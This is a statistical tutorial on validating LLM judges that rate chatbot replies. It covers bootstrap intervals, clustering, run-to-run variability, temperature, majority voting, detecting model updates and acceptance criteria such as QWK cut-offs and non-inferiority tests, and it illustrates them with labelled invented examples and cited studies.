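A reply's ratings on all dimensions should also stay together during resampling. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) resampled whole sessions with a voice assistant, each with its ratings on eight dimensions. Resampling each dimension separately would still give valid intervals for the individual agreement scores, but not for their average, the lowest score or the difference between two scores.

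The right unit to resample isn't always obvious from the data file. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific sentences to test whether seven judges would detect that a claim had become too broad or too confident. The judges detected 38.3% of the edits that made a claim broader and 26.2% of those that made it more confident, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. Because one sentence could produce several edited versions, the researchers resampled the original sentences instead of the edits. Their interval for the gap, on 243 items, was 5.2 to 18.9 points. They also weighted each original sentence equally, so that a sentence with many hedges to delete didn't count more than the others. A team with unequal numbers of replies per prompt must also choose whether to weight prompts or replies equally, and should use the same rule for the score and its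 interval.

Some studies draw groups of cases with replacement and then redraw the cases inside each group, as *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) did with 53 groups. The second draw tends to make the interval somewhat too wide, and it is seldom necessary because resampling whole groups already captures the variation among the cases inside them.

A cluster bootstrap needs enough clusters to draw from. Qiu checked how often nominal 95% intervals from this method contained the true score:

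| Problems | Sources in the sample | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 93% |
| | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 programming tasks | 8 repositories | 91% |
| | 4 repositories | 82% |
| | 2 repositories | 53% |
| | 1 repository | 0% |

With one repository, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width, however many resamples are drawn. Qiu got better coverage (93% to 98%) by estimating the correlation on other data and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. A team with only ten prompts could do the same with a correlation from an earlier judge study, although collecting replies to more prompts would be better.

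If the team sampled a fixed number of replies from each stratum, it should keep those numbers and each reply's weight in every resample. Fixing the numbers at each gold level in the invented table would lower the standard error only from 0.044 to 0.043. The effect can be larger when the judge's performance varies more across strata.

### Comparing two judges

Suppose a second judge rates the same 200 replies and has a QWK of 0.834, with the same standard error of 0.044. Its interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.92 and overlaps the first judge's interval of 0.67 to 0.84. The overlap isn't enough to determine whether the judges are equally good, because both rated the same replies and an unusually hard sample would have lowered both scores.

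The paired bootstrap removes this shared variation. In each resample, the program calculates both judges' QWKs on the same drawn replies and stores the difference. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences form the interval. Its width depends on *r*, the correlation between the two QWKs across resamples:

- standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

If *r* is 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 0.034, and the interval for the difference of 0.08 is 0.01 to 0.15. If each judge had rated a different set of 200 replies, *r* would be 0 and the interval would be −0.04 to 0.20. When separate intervals don't overlap, the paired interval will normally exclude zero, so separate intervals are misleading only when they overlap.

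The audio study could have made this comparison with its existing resamples. Instead, it checked whether the interval for the judge's correlation with human raters overlapped the interval for the raters' correlation with one another. The intervals overlapped on seven of the eight dimensions, and the study cited this as support for treating the judge as equal to a fourth rater. On one of the seven, the handling of accents, the intervals were −0.12 to 0.17 and −0.01 to 0.29, which are wide enough that they could overlap even if the judge were clearly worse.

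*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) used a better design for comparing a judge with the human reference. In each resample, it calculated Krippendorff's alpha twice on the same items, first for the human group and then with a language model replacing one person in that group.

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, show how much the pairing can matter. Three examiners and three language models graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models, with these intervals from 5,000 resamples:

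| | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three examiners | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.71 |
| Three models | 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.91 |
| Difference | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.76 |

The separate intervals overlap between 0.54 and 0.71, yet the interval for the difference excludes zero. (The two alphas differ by 0.41, so the reported 0.39 may be an average over the resamples.)

The lower end of 0.03 is still somewhat suspect, because the 15 answers come from only five participants (four people and a language model), each answering the same three questions. On two of the questions combined, the examiners and the models were equally consistent, with an alpha of 0.75 for each group. The whole gap came from the third question, where the grading rules didn't cover a correct answer that omitted a key legal citation. Resampling whole questions would leave that question out of 30% of resamples, and the difference in those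 would be close to zero. Three questions are too few for a cluster bootstrap or for a claim about bar-exam grading in general, so the 0.03 applies only to other answers to these three questions.

Clusters also affect paired comparisons, but there the correlation to measure is between the item-by-item differences within a cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates the design effect from such differences between two models. If both judges fail on the same prompts, the failures cancel in the difference, so clustering may matter much less than it does for either judge alone.

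### Resamples with no severe replies

A resample may contain no severe replies, which leaves the judge's sensitivity to severe harm undefined (0/0). With 15 severe replies among 200, this practically never happens. With two, it happens in 13% of resamples, and with one, in 37%.

QWK can be undefined in the same way. Suppose the judge and the gold labels both rate the same two replies 2 and the other 198 replies 0. QWK is 1, and it is also 1 in every resample that includes at least one of the two replies. In the other 13% of resamples, all the ratings are 0, so QWK is undefined. The interval runs from 1 to 1 if the program drops those resamples, and from 0 to 1 if it counts them as 0. Chen and colleagues state that their software sets undefined kappas to 0, but on data like these that rule would determine the lower end of the interval.

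A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the resamples at each end. If kappa is undefined in more than 2.5% of them, whatever value the program substitutes can become an end of the interval. The team should report how many resamples were undefined. It can drop a few in 10,000, but if there are hundreds, it should give the counts without an interval for kappa and collect more severe replies. Redrawing until every resample contains a severe reply hides the problem, because it makes severe replies look more common than they were in the sample.

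A bootstrap interval can also be bad when the statistic is defined but depends on only a few cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, the estimated sensitivity of 67.8% depended on two misses among the 100 unflagged replies that people checked. About 13% of resamples would contain neither miss and put the sensitivity at 100%, so the percentile interval would be about 45% to 100%. But the true sensitivity can't be 100%, because people found two misses. A Wilson interval for 2 misses in 100 runs from 0.55% to 7.0%, and applying those rates to the 9,500 unflagged replies gives a sensitivity between about 38% and 88%. This range ignores the smaller uncertainty about the flagged replies, but it is still much more believable than the percentile interval.

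### How many replies to rate

The large-sample formula also gives the number of replies needed for a chosen margin:

- *n* = (1.96 × standard deviation of the contributions / margin)²

With the invented table's standard deviation of 0.626, a margin of ±0.10 needs about 150 replies and a margin of ±0.05 needs about 600. Halving the margin takes four times as many replies. If the replies come in groups of five per prompt with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect raises these numbers to about 330 and 1,320.

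A margin that is adequate for QWK may be too wide for serious cases. To estimate a sensitivity of 67.5% with a margin of about 10 percentage points, the team needs about 84 serious or severe replies. In the invented table, 20% of replies are serious or severe, so the team would need to rate about 420 replies in total, or fewer if it oversamples serious and severe ones.

The number needed also depends on the judge's errors, which are not yet known. In the depression study, the researchers planned for a kappa of 0.8 with a margin of 0.1, and rated 77 notes. GPT-4o reached 0.85 with an interval of 0.78 to 0.90, within the planned margin. Llama-4's interval on the same notes was about twice as wide, at 0.55 to 0.80. Li, Zirikly and colleagues had also kept up to two notes from the same hospital stay in the pool, so the intervals could be slightly too narrow if both notes from a stay ended up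 among the 77. A pilot of about 50 replies gives a rough first value for the standard deviation, but that value will be too low if the pilot contains no large errors. It is sensible to plan for a weaker judge than the team expects.

### What the interval leaves out

Resampling replies measures only the uncertainty from the choice of replies. It holds everything else in the study fixed, including the judge's ratings, which may change if the judge rates the same replies again.

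The bootstrap also treats the human raters as fixed. In the Thai study, leaving out the strictest examiner raises the human alpha from 0.36 to 0.76, above the top of its 95% interval (0.71). Resampling the three raters would be a poor way to measure the effect of who the raters are, since one resample in nine would contain the same person three times. Recalculating alpha with each rater left out in turn is more informative. Akarajaradwong and colleagues did this and got human alphas from 0.22 to 0.76.

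Choosing which ratings to count can also move a score outside its interval. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged how urgently chatbot replies told users to seek medical care, on a four-level scale from home monitoring to the emergency department. Two of the paper's authors rated the same 132 replies without seeing the judge's ratings. The intervals below come from 2,000 resamples of the replies.

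| Pair | Replies | Exact agreement | Linear weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and first person | 131 | 74.8% (67.2–82.4%) | 0.783 (0.708–0.851) |
| Judge and second person | 117 | 83.8% (76.9–89.7%) | 0.846 (0.769–0.911) |
| The two people | 116 | 73.3% (64.7–81.0%) | 0.773 (0.692–0.845) |

The numbers of replies differ because each person could answer "Unclear", and the analysis dropped those replies pair by pair. The second person answered "Unclear" 15 times. When Linzmayer and colleagues counted those answers as disagreement, the judge's agreement with that person fell from 83.8% to 74.2%, below the lower end of its original interval. They report both versions and say only that the judge's agreement was "numerically higher" than the people's, which is all these figures support.

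Biased gold labels are harder to detect because more data makes the result look better. If the raters and the judge consistently miss the same kind of harm, rating 2,000 replies instead of 200 will give a narrower interval around a score that is too high. Resampling the learners' essays in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch also would not have revealed how much Gemini's exact accuracy depended on the rounding of the labels.

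The interval also doesn't measure agreement on kinds of replies missing from the sample. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) gives a Wilson interval of 85.6% to 96.9% for experts' agreement with its judge on medical questions, then notes that this agreement is higher than the 81% between people on MT-Bench, a benchmark of general chatbot conversations. The interval is evidence about agreement on similar medical questions, but the comparison is between two tasks that may differ in difficulty. Similarly, 200 English replies to single questions can give a narrow interval for QWK but no evidence about long conversations or replies in Thai.

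## Measuring how much the judge varies between runs

A judge can rate the same reply 2 on one run and 1 on the next, even with the same rubric. The agreement scores calculated so far for the invented table come from a single run. Rerunning the judge shows how much of its error is random and whether averaging several ratings would help.

### Why the same call can give a different rating

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge has a 70% chance of rating a reply 2 and a 30% chance of rating it 1. At temperature 0.7, the chance of a 2 rises to 77%, and at temperature 0 the judge should always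 answer 2. If the judge writes its reasons first, a small difference in wording can also lead to a different rating.

Ratings can still vary at temperature 0. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. The difference changes which token the model picks only when the top two are almost equally likely, but one changed token can affect everything the model writes after it.

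*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimated how much of the variation between runs comes from temperature. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, at temperature 0.7. Eleven of them also scored a smaller set at temperature 0. Depending on the judge, random sampling caused between 38% and 100% of that variation. Temperature hardly affected how strict the judges were, changing no judge's average score by more than 9 points.

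A provider can also change a model, or the software that runs it, without changing the model's name. Several runs on the same afternoon won't reveal such a change, so checking for one requires the separate test described below.

### How to test it

The team has the judge rate the same replies several times within a short period, with the same prompt, model version and settings. The team should turn off response caching, which returns a stored answer to a repeated request and would make the judge look perfectly consistent. Three to five runs are usually enough. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tried up to ten runs and found that the number of runs had no significant effect on measured self-agreement.

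The judge should rerate every reply, not just the ones it got wrong. If it rerates only the severe replies it missed, it will get some right by luck, but the team won't see which severe replies the judge caught the first time and would miss the next.

Four figures describe the results:

- Share of items with identical ratings: the share that get the same level in every run. This falls as runs are added. If a judge gives each item its usual level 90% of the time and one other level otherwise, 82% of items match over two runs, 73% over three and 59% over five.
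- Self-agreement QWK: the quadratic weighted kappa between two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs.
- Within-item standard deviation: the square root of the average variance of an item's ratings. For example, the ratings 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2 have a variance of 0.3 (dividing by the number of runs minus one).
- Range of QWK: the lowest and highest QWK with the gold labels in any run.

Suppose repeated runs on the 200 invented replies give an average within-item variance of 0.12, a standard deviation of 0.35 levels. If the ratings of any one reply never differ by more than one level, 24% of replies (48 of 200) get a different rating from one run to the next.

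The judge's ratings in a single run have a variance of 0.766. Of this, 0.12 is variation between runs, and the remaining 0.646 comes from stable differences between replies. Two runs share only the stable part, so their covariance is 0.646. If both runs have the same mean and variance, the covariance formula for QWK gives a self-agreement of 0.646 / 0.766 = 0.84.

Self-agreement also depends on how much the replies differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models use a 1-to-10 scale to score pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. The within-item standard deviation was about 0.60, or 7% of the scale's length, compared with 12% for the invented judge. But the intraclass correlation between runs was only 0.58 for one model and 0.77 for the other. Nearly all the answers were good, with average scores above 9, so small random changes in score were large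 compared with the differences between answers.

### What averaging can fix

In the invented table, the judge's mean squared disagreement with the gold labels is 0.415. Of this, 0.12 is random variation between runs, and the other 0.295 would remain if the team averaged the judge's ratings over an unlimited number of runs. Averaging *k* runs leaves 0.295 + 0.12 / *k*. It also reduces the spread of the judge's ratings, and therefore the disagreement expected by chance, so the formula becomes:

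- QWK of the mean of *k* runs = 2 × 0.6365 / (0.9194 + 0.6456 + 0.12 / *k* + 0.0030)

The four terms in the denominator are the variance of the gold labels, the stable variance of the judge's ratings, the random variance and the squared offset. The table shows the results when the team does not round the averages to a level.

| Runs averaged | QWK with the gold labels | Agreement between two such averages |
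|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.754 | 0.843 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.942 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.964 |
| 10 | 0.806 | 0.982 |
| Unlimited | 0.812 | 1 |

Averaging five runs gives most of the possible gain. Adding more runs makes the average more repeatable but brings it hardly any closer to the human ratings. If the judge rates a severe reply as minor in every run, averaging won't correct the error, and it doesn't change the offset of −0.055.

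The essay audit found the same pattern in real scores. Sunkavalli calculated how reliably each judge would reproduce its own score, using the formula behind the last column above:

- reliability over *k* runs = variance between essays / (variance between essays + variance between runs / *k*)

Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below, and their correlations with the human scores were only between 0.47 and 0.56. As the paper puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". The human scores came from essay-correction websites, with one set per essay, so noise in them probably explains part of the low correlations. The audit's four sets of English essays each had two trained raters, which makes a fairer test. Even with three runs averaged, the best judge was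 further from the human scores than the two raters were from each other on three of those four sets. (The audit also measured halo, and found no credible evidence that the judges showed more of it than trained raters.)

A team can report the QWK of 0.80 only if it will also average five unrounded runs when it uses the judge. If the judge will rate each reply only once, the QWK to report is 0.754.

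### Rounding and majority votes

Many teams need a single level for each reply, so they round the average rating or take the most common one. Either method can cancel the benefit of averaging. Suppose human raters gave two replies a 2, and the judge always gives them a 1 or a 2. The table shows the expected squared error for each reply.

| Judge's chance of giving 2 | One run | Unrounded mean of five | Majority of five |
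|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

The unrounded mean reduces the error on both replies. A majority vote reduces it on the reply that the judge usually gets right but increases it on the other, because voting makes the judge's usual answer more likely to be the final rating, even when that answer is wrong. The overall effect therefore depends on how many replies of each kind there are, not on within-item variance alone, so the team has to calculate QWK from the voted ratings to measure it.

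When the ratings cover only two neighbouring levels, rounding the mean of an odd number of runs gives the same result as voting. The methods can differ when the ratings are further apart. For example, ratings of 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3 have a majority of 0 and a rounded mean of 1, and neither shows that the judge rated the reply severe in two of the five runs. A person should read any reply whose ratings are that far apart.

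### Why studies disagree about repeated runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times each on a yes-or-no test of whether summaries matched their source articles. They found that voting improved balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on summaries that matched and on those that didn't.

| Judge | Self-agreement (alpha) | One run, mean ± standard deviation | Majority of three | No sampling |
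|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% ± 2.06 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% ± 0.50 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% ± 0.32 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak because the drops are between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and none is larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

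*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) found almost no benefit from voting. Four models from OpenAI and Google decided whether students had met two or three criteria in 900 conversations about mathematics. At temperature 1, each model's kappa with itself was between 0.89 and 0.97. Increasing the number of votes from one to seven raised kappa with the human majority by less than 0.02 for every model, and the overall gain in accuracy was not significant.

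The two results are compatible, because voting can only remove random variation and Frohn's judges had little of it. If the invented judge had a self-agreement of 0.95 instead of 0.84, even an unlimited number of runs would raise its QWK by only 0.018. Frohn's criteria were yes-or-no, but Frohn cites a similar result by Xue and colleagues on ordinal scales, where five votes improved QWK by less than 1%.

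Frohn's temperature results are harder to explain. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, had a kappa with human raters of 0.750 at temperature 1 but only 0.564 at temperature 0, while the two strongest models scored almost the same at both. Nano's runs at temperature 1 mostly agreed with one another, so removing the randomness should have changed few of its answers. Something else may have differed between the two settings. A team should test the temperature it plans to use instead of assuming that 0 is safer or that 1 is more accurate.

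Yagubyan's judges also chose the better answer in each pair, and on average 13.6% of runs went against the judge's own majority verdict. This flip rate had a median across questions of 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but it was above 20% on eight of the 29 questions for each judge. At temperature 0, the average fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

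Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to batching and rounding, but didn't test this. The study also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. Even a judge with no randomness would flip about half the time if it always chose the first answer, so some of the flips are probably order effects. Yagubyan calculates that 11 votes are needed, on average, for a 95% chance of matching the verdict of all 50 runs. That measures only how stable the verdict is, since no people rated the answers.

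Norman and colleagues repeated each comparison both in the same order and with the answers swapped, to separate variation between runs from the effect of answer order. They ran 16 judges three to five times at temperature 0, with caching off. Average self-agreement was 0.943 on one benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position preference, choosing the same position in about 69% of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also highly consistent, at 0.98 on both benchmarks, but it had a much weaker position preference and some of the highest agreement with the correct labels.

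The table puts the main self-agreement results together. The measures differ, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Study | Task | Temperature | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Does the summary match the article? | Sampling on | Alpha 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Which conversation is better? | Sampling on | Alpha 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Frohn | Did the student meet the criterion? | 1 | Kappa 0.89 to 0.97 |
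| Yagubyan | Which answer is better? | 1 | 86% of runs match the majority |
| Yagubyan | Which answer is better? | 0 | 95% of runs match the majority |
| Norman and colleagues | Which answer is better? | 0 | 0.94 and 0.91 |

Consistency depends a great deal on the task, since the same three open-weight judges were less consistent when comparing conversations than when checking summaries. Frohn's criteria came with notes and sample answers, which probably made them easier to apply consistently. Temperature also affects consistency, as the two rows for Yagubyan show. The effect of scale length is less clear because none of these studies reran the same items on scales of different lengths. A longer scale gives a judge more ways to change its rating by one level, but each change is a smaller part of the scale.

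### Repeated runs in safety evaluations

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, used GPT-5's agreement with itself as a baseline for other judges' serious errors. Judges of several sizes rated chatbot conversations from eight Norwegian scenarios on five levels of severity. The researchers counted how often each judge gave one of the two mildest ratings to a conversation that GPT-5 had placed in one of the two most severe levels. The smallest judge did this in 44% of cases, and two larger ones in about 10%. When the researchers repeated the audit, GPT-5 gave one of the two mildest ratings in 4% of the cases it had originally rated as severe.

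A rate of 10% is therefore about six points higher than the 4% rate at which GPT-5 disagrees with itself. But GPT-5's ratings may be wrong, so these figures don't show how many severe conversations people would say the judges missed. The 4% may also overstate how much GPT-5 varies as a judge, because the repeated audits generated new conversations.

Gautam and colleagues ran each audit ten times and report that scores become stable to within about one point on a scale of 0 to 100. For chatbots with their safety training intact, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and the score from nine runs was only 0.9 points from it. The nine-run figure overstates the precision because those nine runs are also in the ten-run average. If the runs are independent, this overlap alone would shrink the gap to about a ninth of the single-run gap, as they found. By the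 same arithmetic, a ten-run average would typically be nearly three points from the average of an unlimited number of runs. It is therefore precise enough to detect a 20-point difference between chatbots but not a five-point one.

Rerunning a judge on identical text also doesn't show whether its rating would change if the same content were worded differently. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 350 prompts in six languages. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply and its translations, including whether it was safe and whether it refused the request.

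For replies about violence and other obvious harms, most judges were consistent across languages on whether the reply was a refusal, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.99. For replies that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance, raw agreement on safety was often very high but alpha was low. Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, with an alpha of 0.09. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched every time, but only because it gave every reply the same verdict, which leaves alpha undefined. (It had also written the replies.)

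Vishnubhotla and colleagues call this self-consistency, but it differs from agreement between repeated runs. They used each provider's default temperature and didn't repeat identical calls, so their results combine the effect of language with random variation. Some machine translations may also have changed the content of a reply. A team measuring the effect of wording should also rerun the original text and check how much further agreement falls when the wording changes.

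### Reporting runs and replies together

Running the judge three times on the same 200 replies gives 600 ratings but only 200 independent items. A severe reply that the judge rates as harmless in all three runs would count as three errors in the pooled table. Treating the 600 ratings as independent would reduce the standard error of QWK from 0.626 / √200 = 0.044 to 0.626 / √600 = 0.026 and narrow the 95% interval to about 0.70 to 0.80.

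Rerunning the judge reduces the uncertainty much less. If the random variation is spread evenly over the replies, the QWKs of separate runs on the invented table would have a standard deviation of about 0.017. Averaging the QWKs of three runs would lower the standard error only from 0.044 to 0.042, and no number of runs would bring it below 0.041, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 200 replies. To get the smaller standard error, the team would need 600 different replies, each with a gold label.

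For an interval that describes the judge in a single run, the bootstrap can draw replies first and then one run for each drawn reply:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 200 of the 200 replies at random, with replacement
    for each drawn reply, draw one of its five judge ratings
    compute QWK with the gold labels and store it
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles
```

If several replies share a prompt, the program should draw prompts instead of single replies. For the unrounded mean of five runs, it should use the mean of each reply's original five ratings. Redrawing those ratings would count some of the random variation twice and make the interval slightly too wide.

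On the invented table, the interval for a single run is still about 0.67 to 0.84. An ordinary bootstrap of one run gives nearly the same interval, because the random errors are already in that run's ratings. Extra runs are needed to separate the uncertainty that comes from the judge from the uncertainty that comes from the choice of replies.

Drawing a separate run for each reply assumes that the errors are unrelated across replies. If one run was stricter on every reply, perhaps because the provider changed something that day, the program would mix its ratings with the others and hide the shift. The team should compare the runs' mean ratings first. With a within-item variance of 0.12, the means of two runs on 200 replies should differ by less than about 0.07 levels in 95% of cases.

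The report can give the results in a few lines, as in this invented example:

The judge rated all 200 replies five times with the same model version at temperature 1. QWK with the gold labels averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.73 to 0.77 (standard deviation 0.017). The 95% interval for a single run was 0.67 to 0.84. QWK between the judge's own runs was 0.84.

### Checking for changes after a model update

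An update can change a judge's scores far more than random variation does. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays. A positive change in the average score means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of model | Change in mean score (scale 0 to 1,000) | 90% interval for the change in QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
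| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

A judge's score for a single essay varied between runs with an average standard deviation of about 43 points. Over 977 essays, this would move the mean by only one or two points, so even the smallest change in the table is far larger than random variation. All of these changes were between named models, so they show how much an update can change scores but not how often providers make changes without announcing them.

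QWK alone can miss a change in strictness. On average, the older Llama model scored essays 30 points higher than people did, and the newer one scored them 40 points lower. QWK hardly changed, partly because it depends on the square of the offset, so offsets of similar size in opposite directions affect it similarly.

The team can detect updates by having the judge rerate a fixed set of replies at regular intervals. In Sunkavalli's simulations, comparing the scores of 20 essays detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Monitoring QWK was less sensitive, and with 20 essays it detected the 133-point change only 77% of the time.

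The number of replies needed depends on the smallest change that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the mean rating at the usual 5% level, it is approximately:

- number of replies = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences between runs / change to detect)²

For the invented judge, this standard deviation is √(2 × 0.12) = 0.49 levels. Detecting a change of a quarter of a level therefore takes about 30 replies, and detecting a change of a tenth takes about 190. These numbers will be higher if the update affects some replies more than others. The set should include plenty of severe replies, because if it has only a few, a judge that becomes more lenient only on those may have almost the same mean rating as before.

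If the ratings have changed, the new version should rate all the replies that have gold labels, so that the team can recalculate its agreement without new human ratings. Subtracting the change in the mean would not be enough, because QWK changed clearly in four of the five comparisons and fell in two of those. Ratings from the two versions also shouldn't go on the same chart without a marked break, because replacing Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 would have made the same essays look 133 points worse.

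## Deciding whether the judge is good enough, and reporting it

The invented judge has a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.754 with the gold labels and misses 13 of the 40 serious or severe replies. Whether that is good enough depends on what the judge will be used for, but researchers often apply a general rule instead. The usual rules are verbal labels for kappa, fixed cut-offs, comparisons with the human range, and formal statistical tests. The invented judge passes some of these and fails others.

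### Verbal bands and fixed cut-offs

In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch gave verbal labels to ranges of kappa, and studies of judges still quote these labels. *Judge's Verdict* lists them as poor (below 0), slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80).

A band can describe a result in words, but it is a poor rule for accepting a judge, because the label depends heavily on the statistic and can change with the sample. The agreement in the invented table is "moderate" without weights (0.531), "substantial" with quadratic weights (0.754) and, if the bands are stretched to cover Gwet's AC2, "almost perfect" (0.897). On the mostly harmless sample, the same judge's QWK drops to 0.598, which is "moderate".

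Essay scoring has more specific rules. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, a memo from the testing organisation ETS, list three criteria that Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed in 2012:

- QWK or correlation with human scores of at least 0.70
- QWK less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters
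- a standardised mean difference (the offset divided by the standard deviation of the ratings) of less than 0.15

The reason for 0.70 is that, at that correlation, the automated scores account for about half the variance in human scores (0.7² = 0.49). Strictly, this doesn't apply to QWK.

Checking the second criterion requires a figure for agreement between human raters, which the invented table lacks. Suppose three people rated the 200 replies, with an average QWK of 0.74 between pairs of raters and 0.69 between the judge and each rater. The drop is then 0.05. (The judge's QWK of 0.754 is against the raters' consensus, so it can't be compared with the 0.74.) The standardised mean difference is −0.055 / 0.959 = −0.06, so the judge meets all three criteria despite missing a third of the serious or severe replies.

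These criteria suit tests in which many scores add up to one result. In the English test that Casabianca and colleagues studied, the item they examined was worth 2 of 43 points, so an error on it could change a student's total only slightly. A developer who blocks or releases a reply based on one rating has no other scores to reduce the effect of an error.

The judge's point estimate of 0.754 is above 0.70, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.84, so the true value could be below 0.70. If the estimate stayed at 0.754, the team would need about 520 replies to raise the lower end of the interval to 0.70.

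### Falling within the human range

*Judge's Verdict* compares 54 model judges with three human experts who scored the same 1,994 answers for accuracy. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. The researchers then averaged the judge's kappas with the three experts, subtracted the average kappa between experts, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the experts' three kappas. They called a judge "human-like" if the result, *z*, was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 27 judges that passed both steps, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

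The standard deviation of three kappas is an unreliable basis for a decision. If the three pairs of people who rated the invented replies had QWKs of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.77, the judge's 0.69 would give a *z* of −2.0 and it would fail. With 0.66, 0.74 and 0.82, the average would be the same but *z* would be −0.8, so the judge would pass. The rule is therefore easier to pass when one rater agrees poorly with the others.

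The label "super-consistent" also depends on tiny differences. The four judges with this label had kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, compared with 0.801 between experts. The judge with 0.804 was labeled super-consistent even though GPT-4.5, with 0.806, was labeled human-like. Widening the human range to 1.5 standard deviations made all four human-like. The *z*-scores don't fit the expert kappa of 0.801, since a judge with a kappa of 0.780 had a *z* of −0.04, which implies a human average of about 0.78. The paper explains that the human average changes with the judge in the group, but its formula for that average uses only the experts' ratings.

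Even a clear lead over the human reference would have more than one explanation. In the earlier example, two raters who were each right 80% of the time agreed on 68% of yes-or-no questions. A judge that was right 95% of the time would agree with either of them on 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. So higher agreement can mean that the judge makes fewer mistakes, but it can also mean that the judge follows the most common opinion and misses what a more careful minority noticed. *Judge's Verdict* presents both explanations and acknowledges that its data can't distinguish between them.

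To investigate, a safety team can collect the replies on which the judge sided with two raters against a third, and ask another expert to rate them without seeing the earlier ratings. If the expert often sides with the third rater, the judge's high agreement is a warning sign. The name "super-consistent" is misleading because the test measures the judge's agreement with people, not with itself.

### Non-inferiority

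A team can use a non-inferiority test to check whether the judge is at most slightly worse than a human rater. Before seeing the results, the team chooses a margin, the largest loss of agreement it would accept. It then uses the paired bootstrap to compute an interval for the judge's agreement minus the human reference. The judge passes if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin.

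Accepting the judge because a test finds no significant difference between it and the human raters is a common mistake. The table shows why, using invented studies and a margin of 0.10.

| Replies | Judge minus human QWK | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.15 | −0.34 to 0.04 | No | Not shown |
| 200 | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −0.04 | −0.06 to −0.02 | Yes | Yes |

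The study with 20 replies finds no significant difference because it is too small to detect most differences, and its interval includes judges far worse than a person. If a judge's QWK were truly 0.15 below the human figure, about two-thirds of studies with 20 replies would still find no significant difference, but almost no studies with 200 replies would. The shortcut therefore makes a worse judge more likely to pass when a team collects less data. In the study with 2,000 replies, the judge is significantly worse than people, but by an amount the team had decided to accept.

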